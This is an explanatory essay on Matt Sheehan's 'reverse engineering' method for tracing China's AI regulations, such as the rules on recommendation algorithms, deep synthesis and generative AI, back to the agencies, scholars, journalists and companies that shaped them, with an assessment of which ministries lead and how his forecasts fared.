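# Matt Sheehan's method for studying Chinese AI policy: tracing rules to the ministries, scholars and firms that shape them

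## What Sheehan claims about how China makes AI policy

Since 2021 the Chinese government has issued binding national rules on some of the most common uses of artificial intelligence (AI): the algorithms that pick what people see in a news feed, software that generates or alters images, sound and text, and chatbots. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) argues that "mid-level bureaucrats, academics, technologists, journalists, and policy researchers at platform tech companies" shaped these rules. Many people abroad assume that Xi Jinping, who leads both the country and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), handed them down. Sheehan says that Xi and other senior leaders sometimes give general guidance, but that the rules did not come from "top-down edicts from CCP leadership". A year earlier, in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) gave a shorter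 list, setting out to show how "Chinese academics, bureaucrats, and journalists shaped the regulations".

Matt Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and co-directs its China AI Initiative. According to his Carnegie biography, he lived and worked in China for six years, speaks fluent Mandarin, and wrote a book on the ties between China and California.

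Sheehan's claim that Chinese AI policy is "not top-down" is about who decided what the rules contain, not whose concerns started the process. He traces the first two major regulations to officials inside the party-state (the combined institutions of the party and the government), who had long worried about what circulates online. That worry became the core of both regulations, and people further down in the state or outside it supplied much of the rest. "Not top-down" is therefore a little stronger than what the 2024 paper goes on to show, which is closer to saying that the party's concerns started the process and others filled in the content. Sheehan draws the process as a "policy funnel" that runs from events in the world, through ideology and public debate, to the ministries.

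### Two habits Sheehan argues against

Foreign commentary, Sheehan complained in 2023, tends to treat China's AI rules either as worthless paper or as a political prop.

Sheehan argues that China's AI rules matter even though Xi and the party have unchecked power to ignore them. He grants some truth to the objection that the rules are "worthless paper" and that analysts can learn nothing from their text, but answers that companies still have to build products to the requirements. The companies then carry those default settings into export markets and fund research into ways of complying. The record since then partly supports both views. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, report that the early rules pushed platforms to add a switch for turning recommendations off, but that many provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague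 for anyone to enforce.

Sheehan's example of China's rules being used as a political prop comes from Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate. Announcing plans to regulate AI in 2023, Schumer called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival "write the rules of the road". This implies that China regulates AI in order to lead the world in regulating it. Sheehan thinks global leadership was a "nice-to-have" rather than the motive, and points to what Chinese officials chose to regulate first. They started with recommendation algorithms, which were a side issue in the international debate, and the regulation doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence". A government whose aim was global leadership would have picked something else.

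That argument is good for 2021 and 2022 but less reliable for later years, because by 2025 Singer and Sheehan were describing China as positioned for global leadership in AI governance.

### The bodies that make the rules

China has two overlapping hierarchies, party and government. Ministries formally belong to the government, but real political power lies with the party, which works through direct reporting lines and through party committees inside state organisations, as Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bureaucracy from 2026. Above the ministries sit the State Council, roughly a cabinet, and the National People's Congress, the legislature. Neither took part in writing the early AI regulations. Five bodies beneath them matter most for what follows:

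- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and has drafted most of the binding AI rules. Its central mission is control of online content, so it first looked at AI for what the technology might do to the flow of news and opinion. In the past two years or so it has also taken up AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them, often through a think tank called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).
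- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is mainly interested in research. It led the early AI plans, and since a reorganisation in 2023 it has mostly advised the leadership on science and funded big national projects.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and has a lot of say over funding. After ChatGPT exposed how far Chinese companies had fallen behind, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though nobody announced this publicly.
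- The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is the top antitrust authority, and its interest is in monopolies and unfair competition. It has a role in standards too. SAMR was the source for Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

These bodies compete with each other, and which one leads has changed more than once since 2017. Sheehan warns that turf wars between them are very hard to make out from abroad, and that parts of the guide are informed speculation.

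### Plans, regulations and standards

Chinese authorities publish several kinds of AI document, and anyone who mixes them up will probably also get wrong who is in charge.

A development plan sets goals and directs funding. It gives companies opportunities but no specific duties. The best known is the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, in which the State Council said it aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ministries, provinces and companies supported the plan, and cities offered subsidies as they competed to become AI hubs.

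Duties come from binding regulations, and the CAC, the NDRC and the ministries have issued almost all of those on AI. The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms requires platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations. The 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, requires providers to watermark what their systems produce.

Technical standards put numbers on duties that a regulation leaves vague. Three months after regulators finished their 2023 rules on generative AI, a Chinese standards body published a draft with tests that a model would have to pass before its developer could register it with the government. For prompts on sensitive subjects such as ideology or race, more than 90 percent of the model's outputs would have to be acceptable. Such a standard has force because regulators use it. By then, Sheehan reports,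 officials had begun to withhold registration until a model satisfied them, which made registration close to licensing.

National laws rank above all of these, and China does not yet have one devoted to AI. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. It amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to add an article on AI, which directs the state to support innovation and strengthen ethical governance but sets no detailed obligations for companies.

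Sheehan's claim is about China's AI regulations, not the 2017 plan. The plan came from the top of the government and is full of national ambition, so someone who reads only that document may well conclude that Chinese AI policy comes from the top.

### Three things Sheehan does not claim

It is easy to hear more in the argument than Sheehan puts there.

Sheehan says that scholars and journalists argue about AI rules within limits set by the party, so his account does not imply that China is pluralist. Few of them go against official ideology, and no proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes is considered. There is almost no room for debate on a subject like Taiwan. There is more on AI, perhaps because the questions are technical and new, and because ministries and state companies have not had decades to entrench their interests. This tolerance of debate does not extend to organising. Police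 were detaining the leaders of food-delivery drivers' strikes in the same period in which regulators wrote protections for drivers whose schedules are set by an algorithm.

In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the "direction of travel" and provides "the ultimate backstop for decisions". But as of 2023 and 2024, Sheehan doubted that Xi had involved himself in the details of AI rules.

Finally, Sheehan writes that the rules China makes in response to public anger about companies give citizens "meaningful protection from Chinese companies" but no such protection from the party-state. The 2024 paper compares China's algorithm registry with New York City's public directory of the algorithms that its own agencies use. The Chinese registry covers algorithms used by private companies, and regulators publish only a fraction of what the companies file.

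### What the two papers cover

The 2023 paper covers "national-level policy documents that explicitly and primarily target AI or algorithms". Sheehan leaves out local rules, including those on self-driving cars, and national policies meant to stimulate the industry. He also leaves out broader laws that happen to affect AI, such as the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. The 2024 paper is narrower, covering the CAC's own rules on public-facing online algorithms and generative AI. It examines two of them closely, the regulations on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis. Neither paper examines military AI.

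Some of the outside influence Sheehan describes in these two papers may reflect how the CAC works rather than how China makes AI policy in general, because the CAC led the drafting of every regulation he analyzes. The agency knows a great deal about controlling content but much less about the technical and legal side of AI, so it consults outsiders. More than a hundred experts may advise on a single regulation, and some of them write parts of the draft. Sheehan also judges the CAC to be unusually sensitive to public outcry, since its staff spend their days monitoring and censoring online discussion. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a separate guide from June 2026, names the army and the Ministry of State Security among the Chinese bodies involved in AI. Sheehan's two papers give no reason to think that journalists or company researchers have much influence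 at either.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

The idea behind the claim dates to *Policy making in China* (Lieberthal and Oksenberg, 1988), which introduced a framework that political scientists call "fragmented authoritarianism." In this framework, one party rules, but agencies and localities bargain over the content of policy.

Lieberthal restated it in the introduction to a volume edited by Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, arguing that authority "below the very peak" of the system is "fragmented and disjointed". Each ministry has its own rank and field, and a project often needs the consent of several bodies that can't give each other orders. Because each can in effect block the others, they bargain. The economic reforms that began in the late 1970s strengthened this pattern. Local governments and agencies gained money from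 outside the central budget, and leaders became less likely to purge or demote people for backing an idea that lost. Lieberthal added that none of this makes the top leaders helpless.

Lieberthal also acknowledged that the evidence was lopsided. The introduction describes six clusters of bureaucracy, but the model rested almost entirely on the economic one, because foreign scholars could get interviews there. The party's core propaganda offices stayed much more closed to them. This matters for Sheehan because the CAC, which deals mainly with online content, has more in common with the propaganda cluster than with the economic planners. If ministries also bargain over the CAC's rules, the model holds in a part of the system for which its founders had little evidence.

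Early versions of the theory were mostly about officials. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, argued that journalists, non-governmental organisations and officials only marginally connected to a policy had since found ways to influence it. Mertha calls them "policy entrepreneurs", people who put their time and reputation into promoting an idea. They gain influence by reframing the issue. In a dispute over a hydropower project at Yangliuhu, supporters presented the plan as economic development for China's west. Opponents recast it as a threat to cultural heritage, a 2,000-year-old irrigation system, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau legitimate grounds to join the dispute.

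Others had noticed journalists and other outsiders in Chinese policymaking before Sheehan did. Sheehan traces their influence, along with that of academics and company policy researchers, to particular terms and clauses of the AI rules, partly to predict future policy. Over the previous decade, other analysts had become quick at translating and explaining Chinese technology policies once they were out. Sheehan wanted to start earlier, with "the early signals of what policies are likely to come", and suggested looking for them at CAICT, among scholars such as Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, and at an institute at Tsinghua University. How long this keeps working depends partly on whether policymaking stays fragmented. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that Chinese AI policy is already moving away from fragmentation and towards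 "securitisation", the treatment of AI as a matter of security.

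## Tracing a rule back to its sources

Sheehan's name for the method is "reverse engineering". He starts with a finished regulation, splits it into its terms, concepts and requirements, and follows each part back to where it came from. Sheehan describes those opening moves directly and shows the rest by doing them. His cases suggest six steps that another researcher could repeat:

1. List the distinctive terms and separate requirements in the final text, and mark any that look out of place.
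2. Search Chinese state media for the first uses of each term, and note what the early articles were about.
3. Compare the published draft with the final version, clause by clause.
4. Look for the same wording in older regulations and party documents.
5. Read what think tanks, technical committees and company research institutes published while officials were preparing the rule.
6. Ask people who advised on the drafting where a clause came from.

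The media search only works for unusual terms. "Algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) is rare enough that Sheehan could find when and in what context it entered state media. Because the party uses its newspapers to announce priorities, he treats the number of articles mentioning a term as a rough proxy for the party's interest in it. He also separates articles that help prepare a policy from those that explain one already made, since only the first kind helps to locate a source.

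The interviews matter most because usually only someone involved in the drafting can say whether the drafters used an idea. The earlier steps can show only that the idea existed before the rule did.

### The four layers of the policy funnel

Sheehan sorts what he finds into the four layers of his policy funnel. The first layer, real-world roots, consists of the economic, political, social and technological conditions behind a rule. A new app or business model creates a problem, and conditions such as the outlook for growth limit how regulators can respond. Xi's worldview and party ideology, the second layer, shape how officials understand the problem. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions. Finally, the party and state bureaucracies turn some of the proposals into a legal text.

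Sheehan warns against reading the funnel as a one-way process. Rules "often pinball forward and backward" between the layers, he says, and the order and importance of the layers vary with the issue. Regulators may punish a company first, then ask experts what a rule should contain, and only then get the party leadership to endorse the topic, which is roughly what happened with recommendation algorithms. Because the funnel is this flexible, almost any history would fit it. It is more useful as a list of places to look for a rule's sources than as a theory of which sources matter.

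### From a news app to a regulation

Between 2014 and 2016, state media mentioned algorithmic recommendation in passing about once every couple of months, in articles on business and technology. In late 2016 and early 2017 the mentions became more frequent and more hostile, and several articles attacked Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), a personalised news feed from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. By 2016 Toutiao was the most popular news app in China.

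In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao's algorithm existed only to match people with content that interested them. He did not think the company should teach users values, and he rejected the idea that it needed an "editor-in-chief". Earlier that year Xi had demanded that official media serve the party. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, argued in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. The editorial didn't name Toutiao, but its use of Zhang's phrase leaves little doubt that Toutiao was the target.

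The criticism grew through 2017. In July the *People's Daily* ran a piece that China Media Project translated as "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms". From 18 to 20 September, the newspaper's website published three articles. The first blamed the spread of vulgar content on the replacement of human editors by algorithms. The second accused the apps of trapping readers in an "information cocoon", where they never see other views. The last accused Toutiao of copyright violations and ended by asking the government to improve its regulations.

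Regulators then penalised ByteDance. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its default feed of social news with a "New Era" channel, named after one of Xi's slogans. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. Zhang apologised publicly.

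Sheehan then follows the issue through less visible channels. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance led in practice by CAICT to set up a committee on AI and online content. According to a slide deck on the alliance's website, the committee drafted a pledge for companies and technical requirements for news recommendation. By 2020 the alliance was offering a certification based on them. In December 2019 the CAC issued a broad regulation on online content that required platforms to intervene manually in lists of "hot topics". A year later the party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms in a five-year outline for legislation. In August 2021 the CAC published its draft regulation, which also required platforms to intervene in hot topics.

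The evidence for this chain is good, since it consists of dated public documents and some of the wording carries over from one stage to the next. But Sheehan knew how the story ended and could have picked the episodes that led there. Laskai's *Arguing with Robots* reduces this worry because it describes the attack of September 2017, nearly four years before the CAC published any draft. Laskai also thought that Toutiao's offence was to give readers what they wanted, including a feed with less news about Xi. The documents can't prove that the party would have left recommendation algorithms alone if Zhang had been more tactful.

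### Comparing the draft with the final text

The CAC published its draft in August 2021 and the final rule at the turn of the year, so anyone can compare the two. Graham Webster lists five main changes in a summary accompanying Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022), an English version of the final rule. Three more agencies joined the CAC in administering the rule. The final text adds protections for elderly users, a ban on generating fake news, and a separate article on monopolistic conduct, probably at the competition regulator's request. It also drops a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

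The draft and final rule differ in smaller ways too. The draft required platforms to filter out repeated content and break up runs of similar items, whereas the final rule only encourages them to. The final rule also adds "technology ethics review" to the systems that a company must set up. This addition may have come from MOST, which had released a draft policy on the ethics of science and technology in July 2021. The timing fits, but MOST did not sign the algorithm rule, so the connection is unconfirmed.

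The comparison also shows that the worker clause and the algorithm registry were both in the August 2021 draft, as Articles 17 and 20 in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). Sheehan's account could suggest that they arrived later, because he discusses both among the additions made while officials were drafting and revising the rules, although he later places the worker protections in the August draft. Whatever led officials to include workers must therefore have happened before late August 2021. The final text, in Article 20, made the draft's general duty to protect workers' rights more specific by naming pay, rest and vacation.

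### How delivery riders got into the rule

Article 20 covers platforms that use algorithms to dispatch work. Sheehan looked for its source because it has no obvious connection with the CAC's interest in online content.

Sheehan traced the rule to the food-delivery industry. By 2020 the industry had about six million riders, and Meituan and Ele.me held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, and set delivery times and pay. Sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years surveying riders and developing concepts to describe how the algorithms affected them. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on this research for a long exposé, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet their deadlines, and some who died.

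The article spread quickly. Ele.me responded by letting customers offer to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible" time, which many commentators dismissed as shifting the burden onto customers. State media joined the criticism. On 7 July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by SAMR and the CAC, told platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC published its draft in August.

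This is the best-supported of Sheehan's claims about outside influence. Advisers who took part in the drafting told him that the *Renwu* article and the outcry prompted the worker provisions. They had little to gain by saying so, since they were crediting a magazine rather than themselves. Sheehan does not name them or say how many there were.

Their testimony explains why the subject came up, but not how it reached the drafters. The State Council, at the top of the government, had asked for much the same improvements seven weeks before the draft appeared. The drafters may have been following that instruction, which may itself have been a response to the outcry. In that case, the magazine and the State Council both mattered.

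### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

The 2022 rule on AI-generated media began with face-swapping. In February 2019 a user called Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face in place of another's. It went viral, and within two days the user had removed it and apologised. In April a legislative subcommittee announced a ban on using technology to fabricate someone's likeness, saying that "some ministries" had raised the problem. A face-swapping app called Zao topped the download charts that August. In November the CAC and two other bodies ordered conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with deep learning.

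At this stage, state media and officials talked about deepfakes (深度伪造, literally "deep forgery"). The Central Committee used that word in December 2020 when it called for regulation. But the draft the CAC published in January 2022 was about "deep synthesis" (深度合成), and "deepfake" does not appear in the regulation.

Sheehan traces the new term, "deep synthesis", to a May 2020 report from Tencent Research Institute. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games and film business, so it stood to gain a lot from AI-generated content. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career guide, says the research institutes at Tencent and Alibaba effectively speak for the companies on policy. In its report, Tencent's institute called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for all AI-generated content and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. It described uses in entertainment,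 education and healthcare, acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference, and asked governments not to rush into regulation.

The final rule uses the milder term and is as broad as the report, covering text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Sheehan suspects that the report partly backfired on Tencent by drawing regulators' attention to uses of AI they hadn't been thinking about. He acknowledges that regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway.

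The case for Tencent's influence is an inference from timing, as "deep synthesis" had never appeared in state media before the report and came into some use afterwards. In his summary, Sheehan describes companies as "successfully nudging" regulators towards the term, but his later comment that its route into the drafting "remains a mystery" is more reliable.

The August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms slightly weakens the inference. It already refers to "generative or synthetic" algorithms (生成合成) and never to deepfakes. So within nine months of the Central Committee's call, the CAC was using neutral wording close to Tencent's but not the same, and perhaps it would have dropped "deepfake" on its own.

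The best evidence on this question would be a drafter's recollection of using the report, or a submission from Tencent to the CAC. Without either, a researcher could compare the report's definition of deep synthesis with the regulation's, phrase by phrase. Searching engineering journals from before May 2020 would also help. If Chinese engineers were already using the term, Tencent popularised it but did not invent it.

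### Where the algorithm registry came from

Sheehan considers the registry the most consequential part of the two regulations, and offers two possible origins for it.

One is a proposal by Liu Deliang, a legal academic. In 2016 a student died after undergoing bogus medical treatment found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. At a forum on the controversy, Liu called for a registry of algorithms that would include Baidu's, arguing that without one, neither the public nor regulators could know whether the company had tampered with its search results for money. Liu was still pressing for disclosure of corporate algorithms in a newspaper interview in 2019. The proposal at the forum appears to be the earliest public call for such a registry, but nothing else connects it to the rule.

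The other candidate is New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Like the public part of the Chinese registry, it gives a basic description of what each algorithm is for and how it works, and sometimes of the data behind it. An expert pointed to the directory while the CAC was consulting on the recommendation rule, and Sheehan has no similar evidence for Tencent's report. This doesn't show that anyone copied the directory, and Sheehan calls the connection only "possible".

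In any case, when so much of a rule has foreign precedents, its resemblance to any one of them is weak evidence of where the drafters got the idea. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary from 2022 translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that people outside China had already proposed the rule's algorithm audits, ethics reviews and off-switch.

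Sheehan also supplies evidence for a more ordinary explanation. Chinese authorities keep registries of many things, from construction projects to the colour of cars, and the CAC had set one up for blockchains in 2019. The algorithm rule requires registration for services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", a phrase taken almost word for word from a 2018 CAC document on security assessments. Such unusual shared wording is much better evidence of a source than a shared idea is. The CAC seems mostly to have applied its usual practice to a new subject, though Liu and New York may have prompted it. That judgement could change if consultation papers cited either of them, or if an adviser remembered the discussion.

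### What the work demands

Much of this depends on reading Chinese. DigiChina, a Stanford project, publishes careful translations of technology policy, but its version of the worker clause in the August draft refers to algorithms for "platform sign-on and allocation" and "rewards". The Chinese terms are 订单分配 (allocation of orders) and 奖惩 (rewards and penalties). Someone reading only the English would miss that the clause covers how platforms assign deliveries and punish riders.

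In interviews, fifteen researchers who work on China, most of them at universities in western Europe, disagreed about how much Chinese is enough. Nearly all thought the language was important, but some wanted a researcher to be able to follow professional conversation, while another thought advanced Chinese was unnecessary. The answer depends partly on the job, since a historian can manage with reading alone but an ethnographer can't. Most interviewees doubted that machine translation or a Chinese-speaking assistant could fully make up for weak Chinese, because researchers have to understand the context to know what to search for. The interviewers drew mainly on their own contacts, so these answers don't represent the field.

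For beginners, 80,000 Hours recommends the translations from DigiChina, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the ChinAI newsletter. ChinaTalk's *China Policy*, a 2022 career guide, advises readers to be wary of books on China that cite no Chinese sources. It adds that newcomers can contribute a lot just by summarising untranslated Chinese material.

Some useful material is public but obscure, such as the committee's slide deck and companies' entries in the algorithm registry. According to Meituan's entry, its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. An engineering manager at one of the delivery platforms told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, the sort of detail that filings leave out.

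Interviews are the hardest part to repeat, because they depend on contacts that take years to build. One of the fifteen researchers spent the first six months of a year's fieldwork getting access, without conducting a single interview. Living in China helps, though ChinaTalk warns that it can later be an obstacle to getting a government security clearance. Access has also become harder. According to *Researching China in Hard Times*, foreign scholars are losing access even to basic statistics and academic journals. *Rebooting Qualitative Research in China* says conditions for fieldwork are unlikely to improve soon.

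The fifteen also disagreed about how this affects the research. Some were convinced that everyone who works on China self-censors to keep their access. Others thought the problem was exaggerated, and one argued that damaging findings make an article easier to publish. One researcher's editor pushed the other way, wanting a chapter to be more critical than the researcher thought the evidence justified.

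## Telling which ministry leads

Someone without contacts in Beijing can still learn a fair amount about which agency led work on an AI rule, because Chinese regulators publish drafts, name an office that collects comments, and sign the final text. This evidence is easier to interpret if you know the order in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does things.

### How the CAC drafts a rule

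Sheehan reconstructs the sequence for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and warns that it isn't identical for every regulation:

1. One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus writes a text with help from outside experts, sometimes through a formal drafting group.
2. Other bureaus inside the CAC comment on it.
3. Other ministries and agencies with an interest in the subject comment on it.
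4. The CAC publishes a draft and invites comments from companies, experts and the public.
5. The CAC revises the draft and sends it round the ministries again.
6. The CAC publishes the final text, often with other agencies as co-signatories.

Ministries therefore get two chances to ask for changes, and an outsider can't see what they changed before the draft came out.

### Six signs of influence

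| Where to look | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the draft | Which agency took the initiative | Other ministries have already commented in private |
| Which bureau receives comments | Which part of the agency probably wrote the draft | The final text names no bureau, so this stays a guess |
| Who co-signs, and in what order | Which agencies have a stake in the rule | The order may follow protocol |
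| Who coordinates implementation | Who has power once the rule is out | The leadership may not announce the role |
| Which standards body writes the tests | Who decides what counts as compliance | Several committees may work on one subject |
| Which party commission an agency serves | How direct its line to the top leaders is | Access to leaders doesn't bring authority over AI rules |

The bureau that receives comments on a draft rule is a minor clue to who wrote it. Sheehan infers from it that the CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the first two regulations and that its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the one on generative AI. Bureau heads tend to consult experts they already know, and some prefer lawyers while others prefer engineers, so the address for comments also hints at whose articles to read while a rule is still in draft.

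An agency's link to a Party commission is a poor guide to whether it writes the rules. The CAC serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs, so it has a very direct line to power. But MOST became home to a similar office in 2023, for the revived Central Science and Technology Commission, and according to Sheehan, MOST has since been less involved in domestic regulation than before.

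### SAMR and the competition clause

When the CAC finished its rule on recommendation algorithms, it added the article on monopolistic conduct, and SAMR joined as a signatory, along with MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. SAMR was then running a campaign against the big internet platforms that led to changes in two competition laws. SAMR probably asked for the article, which Sheehan sees as part of the bargaining the CAC does to get other agencies to back a rule.

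The deep synthesis regulation offers a rough check on this. SAMR did not sign it, and none of the main requirements Sheehan lists for it concern competition. That fits, but the published texts are also compatible with influence in the other direction. The CAC may have decided on a competition article by itself, perhaps after reading the public comments, and then wanted SAMR's signature because SAMR enforces competition law.

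The CAC issued the drafts of all three of its main AI regulations alone, so every co-signatory's name first appears after the draft stage. SAMR's late appearance therefore doesn't show that it joined late.

### Two lists of signatures

In July 2023 seven bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, China's rules for chatbots and similar systems. The CAC signed first and the NDRC second. Singer and Sheehan treat the NDRC's second place as a sign that it had become a central coordinator of AI policy and a challenger to the CAC. They write that people in China judge an agency's influence partly by signature order and by which ministry coordinates implementation, and that these rankings affect budgets and careers.

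The order of the signatories probably matters less than that. The Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator followed the NDRC. Sheehan's 2023 paper lists the same five bodies in the same order, with two others in between, for the 2021 guidelines on algorithms. This looks like a fixed order of precedence, in which case the NDRC may have come second simply because it ranks above the Ministry of Education. It is more significant that the NDRC signed at all, since it had not signed any of the earlier AI rules listed in the paper.

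Being listed first among the issuing bodies is better evidence that a ministry leads. Eight bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), with MIIT listed first, the CAC second and the NDRC third. MIIT comes after both in the 2023 measures, so its move to first place suggests that it leads this policy. The section on standards also supports this, because the first committee it names is MIIT's own.

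The manufacturing document is a development plan, with targets such as 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027. It also carries out part of "AI+", a wider State Council programme that the NDRC coordinates. MIIT can therefore lead on factories while the NDRC leads the whole programme, but neither role determines who regulates chatbots. The tests for chatbots come mainly from TC260, a standards body under the CAC. Its 2023 draft standard on generative AI allowed less than 4 percent of any training dataset to be objectionable.

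### How the generative AI rule got softer

The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and to ensure that whatever a model generated was "true and accurate". No developer could meet the first requirement for text collected from millions of websites, or the second with a technology that regularly produces false statements.

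Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Large companies, especially Baidu, lobbied more quietly for similar changes. Baidu had released its Ernie Bot chatbot to invited users a month before the draft. According to Singer and Sheehan, the final version reflected many of the experts' suggestions. For example, it requires developers to take effective measures to improve the quality of training data, whereas the draft required them to guarantee it.

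This is fairly good evidence of outside influence, because the scholars made their proposals in public, between two versions that anyone can compare. But it can't separate the scholars' influence from that of the companies, which wanted much the same things. Nor can it separate either group's influence from that of the NDRC, whose main business is economic growth. The leadership had also become more worried about the economy and about falling behind American AI, so it might have relaxed the rule anyway.

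### Who has led since 2017

MOST led AI policy at first. It was probably the main author of the 2017 development plan and certainly led its implementation, while the CAC played only a marginal part. Expert committees attached to MOST then published AI ethics principles in 2019 and 2021.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took the lead on AI regulation between 2020 and 2022, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) signed neither of the first two regulations. By then hundreds of millions of people were getting their news, videos and shopping suggestions from algorithms, and the CAC already regulated online content. It had also expanded into cybersecurity and data, partly through what Sheehan calls "technocratic land grabs".

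In 2023 the CAC lost some influence to the NDRC, which had a new coordinating role. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs runs a working group for this coordination, but he can't confirm it and doesn't know how well the coordination works. Singer and Sheehan describe a more visible tool, assessments of how new regulations would affect the economy and business sentiment, which gave the NDRC a say in other agencies' rules. The same year, the government created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to get more economic use out of data. The new agency took over some of the CAC's powers in that area, but its first director came from the CAC. Sheehan suggests this may have been a political compromise.

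MIIT gained influence at MOST's expense. MOST had led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of research in sensitive fields, including AI, and the party's Central Committee and the State Council later issued a version of its 2021 draft policy in their own names. But MIIT led the work on the final regulation in 2025. Sheehan doesn't say why, but the most likely reason is the 2023 reorganisation, which moved MOST towards strategy and advice.

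People told Sheehan that agencies also competed to control a proposed AI safety institute, a government body that would test advanced models. In 2024 the United States was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, and foreign contacts told China that it would need its own even to be considered for an invitation. Some of China's leading AI experts pressed the government to set one up, and the bureaucracy debated it through the late summer and autumn. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it launched in Paris in early 2025. The association is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan and others heard that it sits under the NDRC.

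This account of the safety institute rests entirely on private conversations. The choice of an association could mean that no agency won outright, or just that an association was the quickest body to set up. It isn't clear that the association has any power beyond what its members already had.

Singer and Sheehan name a key agency for each period since 2017 except the current one, which they marked "TBD" because it was unclear by mid-2025 which agency led. Sheehan's 2026 guide describes different agencies as doing different jobs, which seems more accurate than looking for a single leader.

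### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

Sheehan's first paper, from July 2023, contains several predictions about these agencies, most of them hedged.

Sheehan correctly predicted that MIIT would take on a greater role as regulation moved from online content to industry. The ethics rule is good evidence of this. The manufacturing plan also fits the prediction, but strictly speaking it shouldn't count, because the paper excluded policies meant to promote the AI industry.

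The prediction about MOST was mostly wrong. Sheehan thought it might become more prominent as regulators turned to the underlying technology, and that housing the new party commission would probably help. MOST signed the generative AI measures that month, but it then lost the ethics rule to MIIT, and it is not one of the eight signatories of the manufacturing plan. The commission raised MOST's standing in the party but didn't give it a larger role in regulation.

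Sheehan was half right about the CAC. The paper suggested that the CAC's lead might "grow more tenuous" once regulation went beyond online content, and questioned whether it could keep coordinating the other ministries. The NDRC did take over the coordination, but the CAC remained the main regulator and expanded into the new subjects. In 2025, TC260 and another body under the CAC published a framework of AI risks that covers loss of human control, and TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety and security.

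The biggest gap is that the paper doesn't mention the NDRC, though it discusses the CAC, MOST, MIIT, SAMR, the Ministry of Public Security, the State Council and the legislature, and even points to the new National Data Administration as a body to watch. Nobody had announced the NDRC's role when the paper came out, and the measures with its signature were published later. The omission is harder to excuse in the February 2024 paper, in which Sheehan named MOST, the State Council and the legislature as possible future leaders, because the NDRC's signature had been public for seven months by then.

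### The AI law that has not arrived

Sheehan's forecast for a national AI law was too early. In June 2023 the State Council said it would begin preparing a draft that year. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) shows that by August foreign analysts were already discussing a text proposed by Chinese experts. Sheehan noted there was no firm deadline, but thought an official draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, with six to eighteen months of revision after that. Even his slowest timeline would have produced a law by about mid-2026. The government instead postponed the law and kept adjusting its existing rules.

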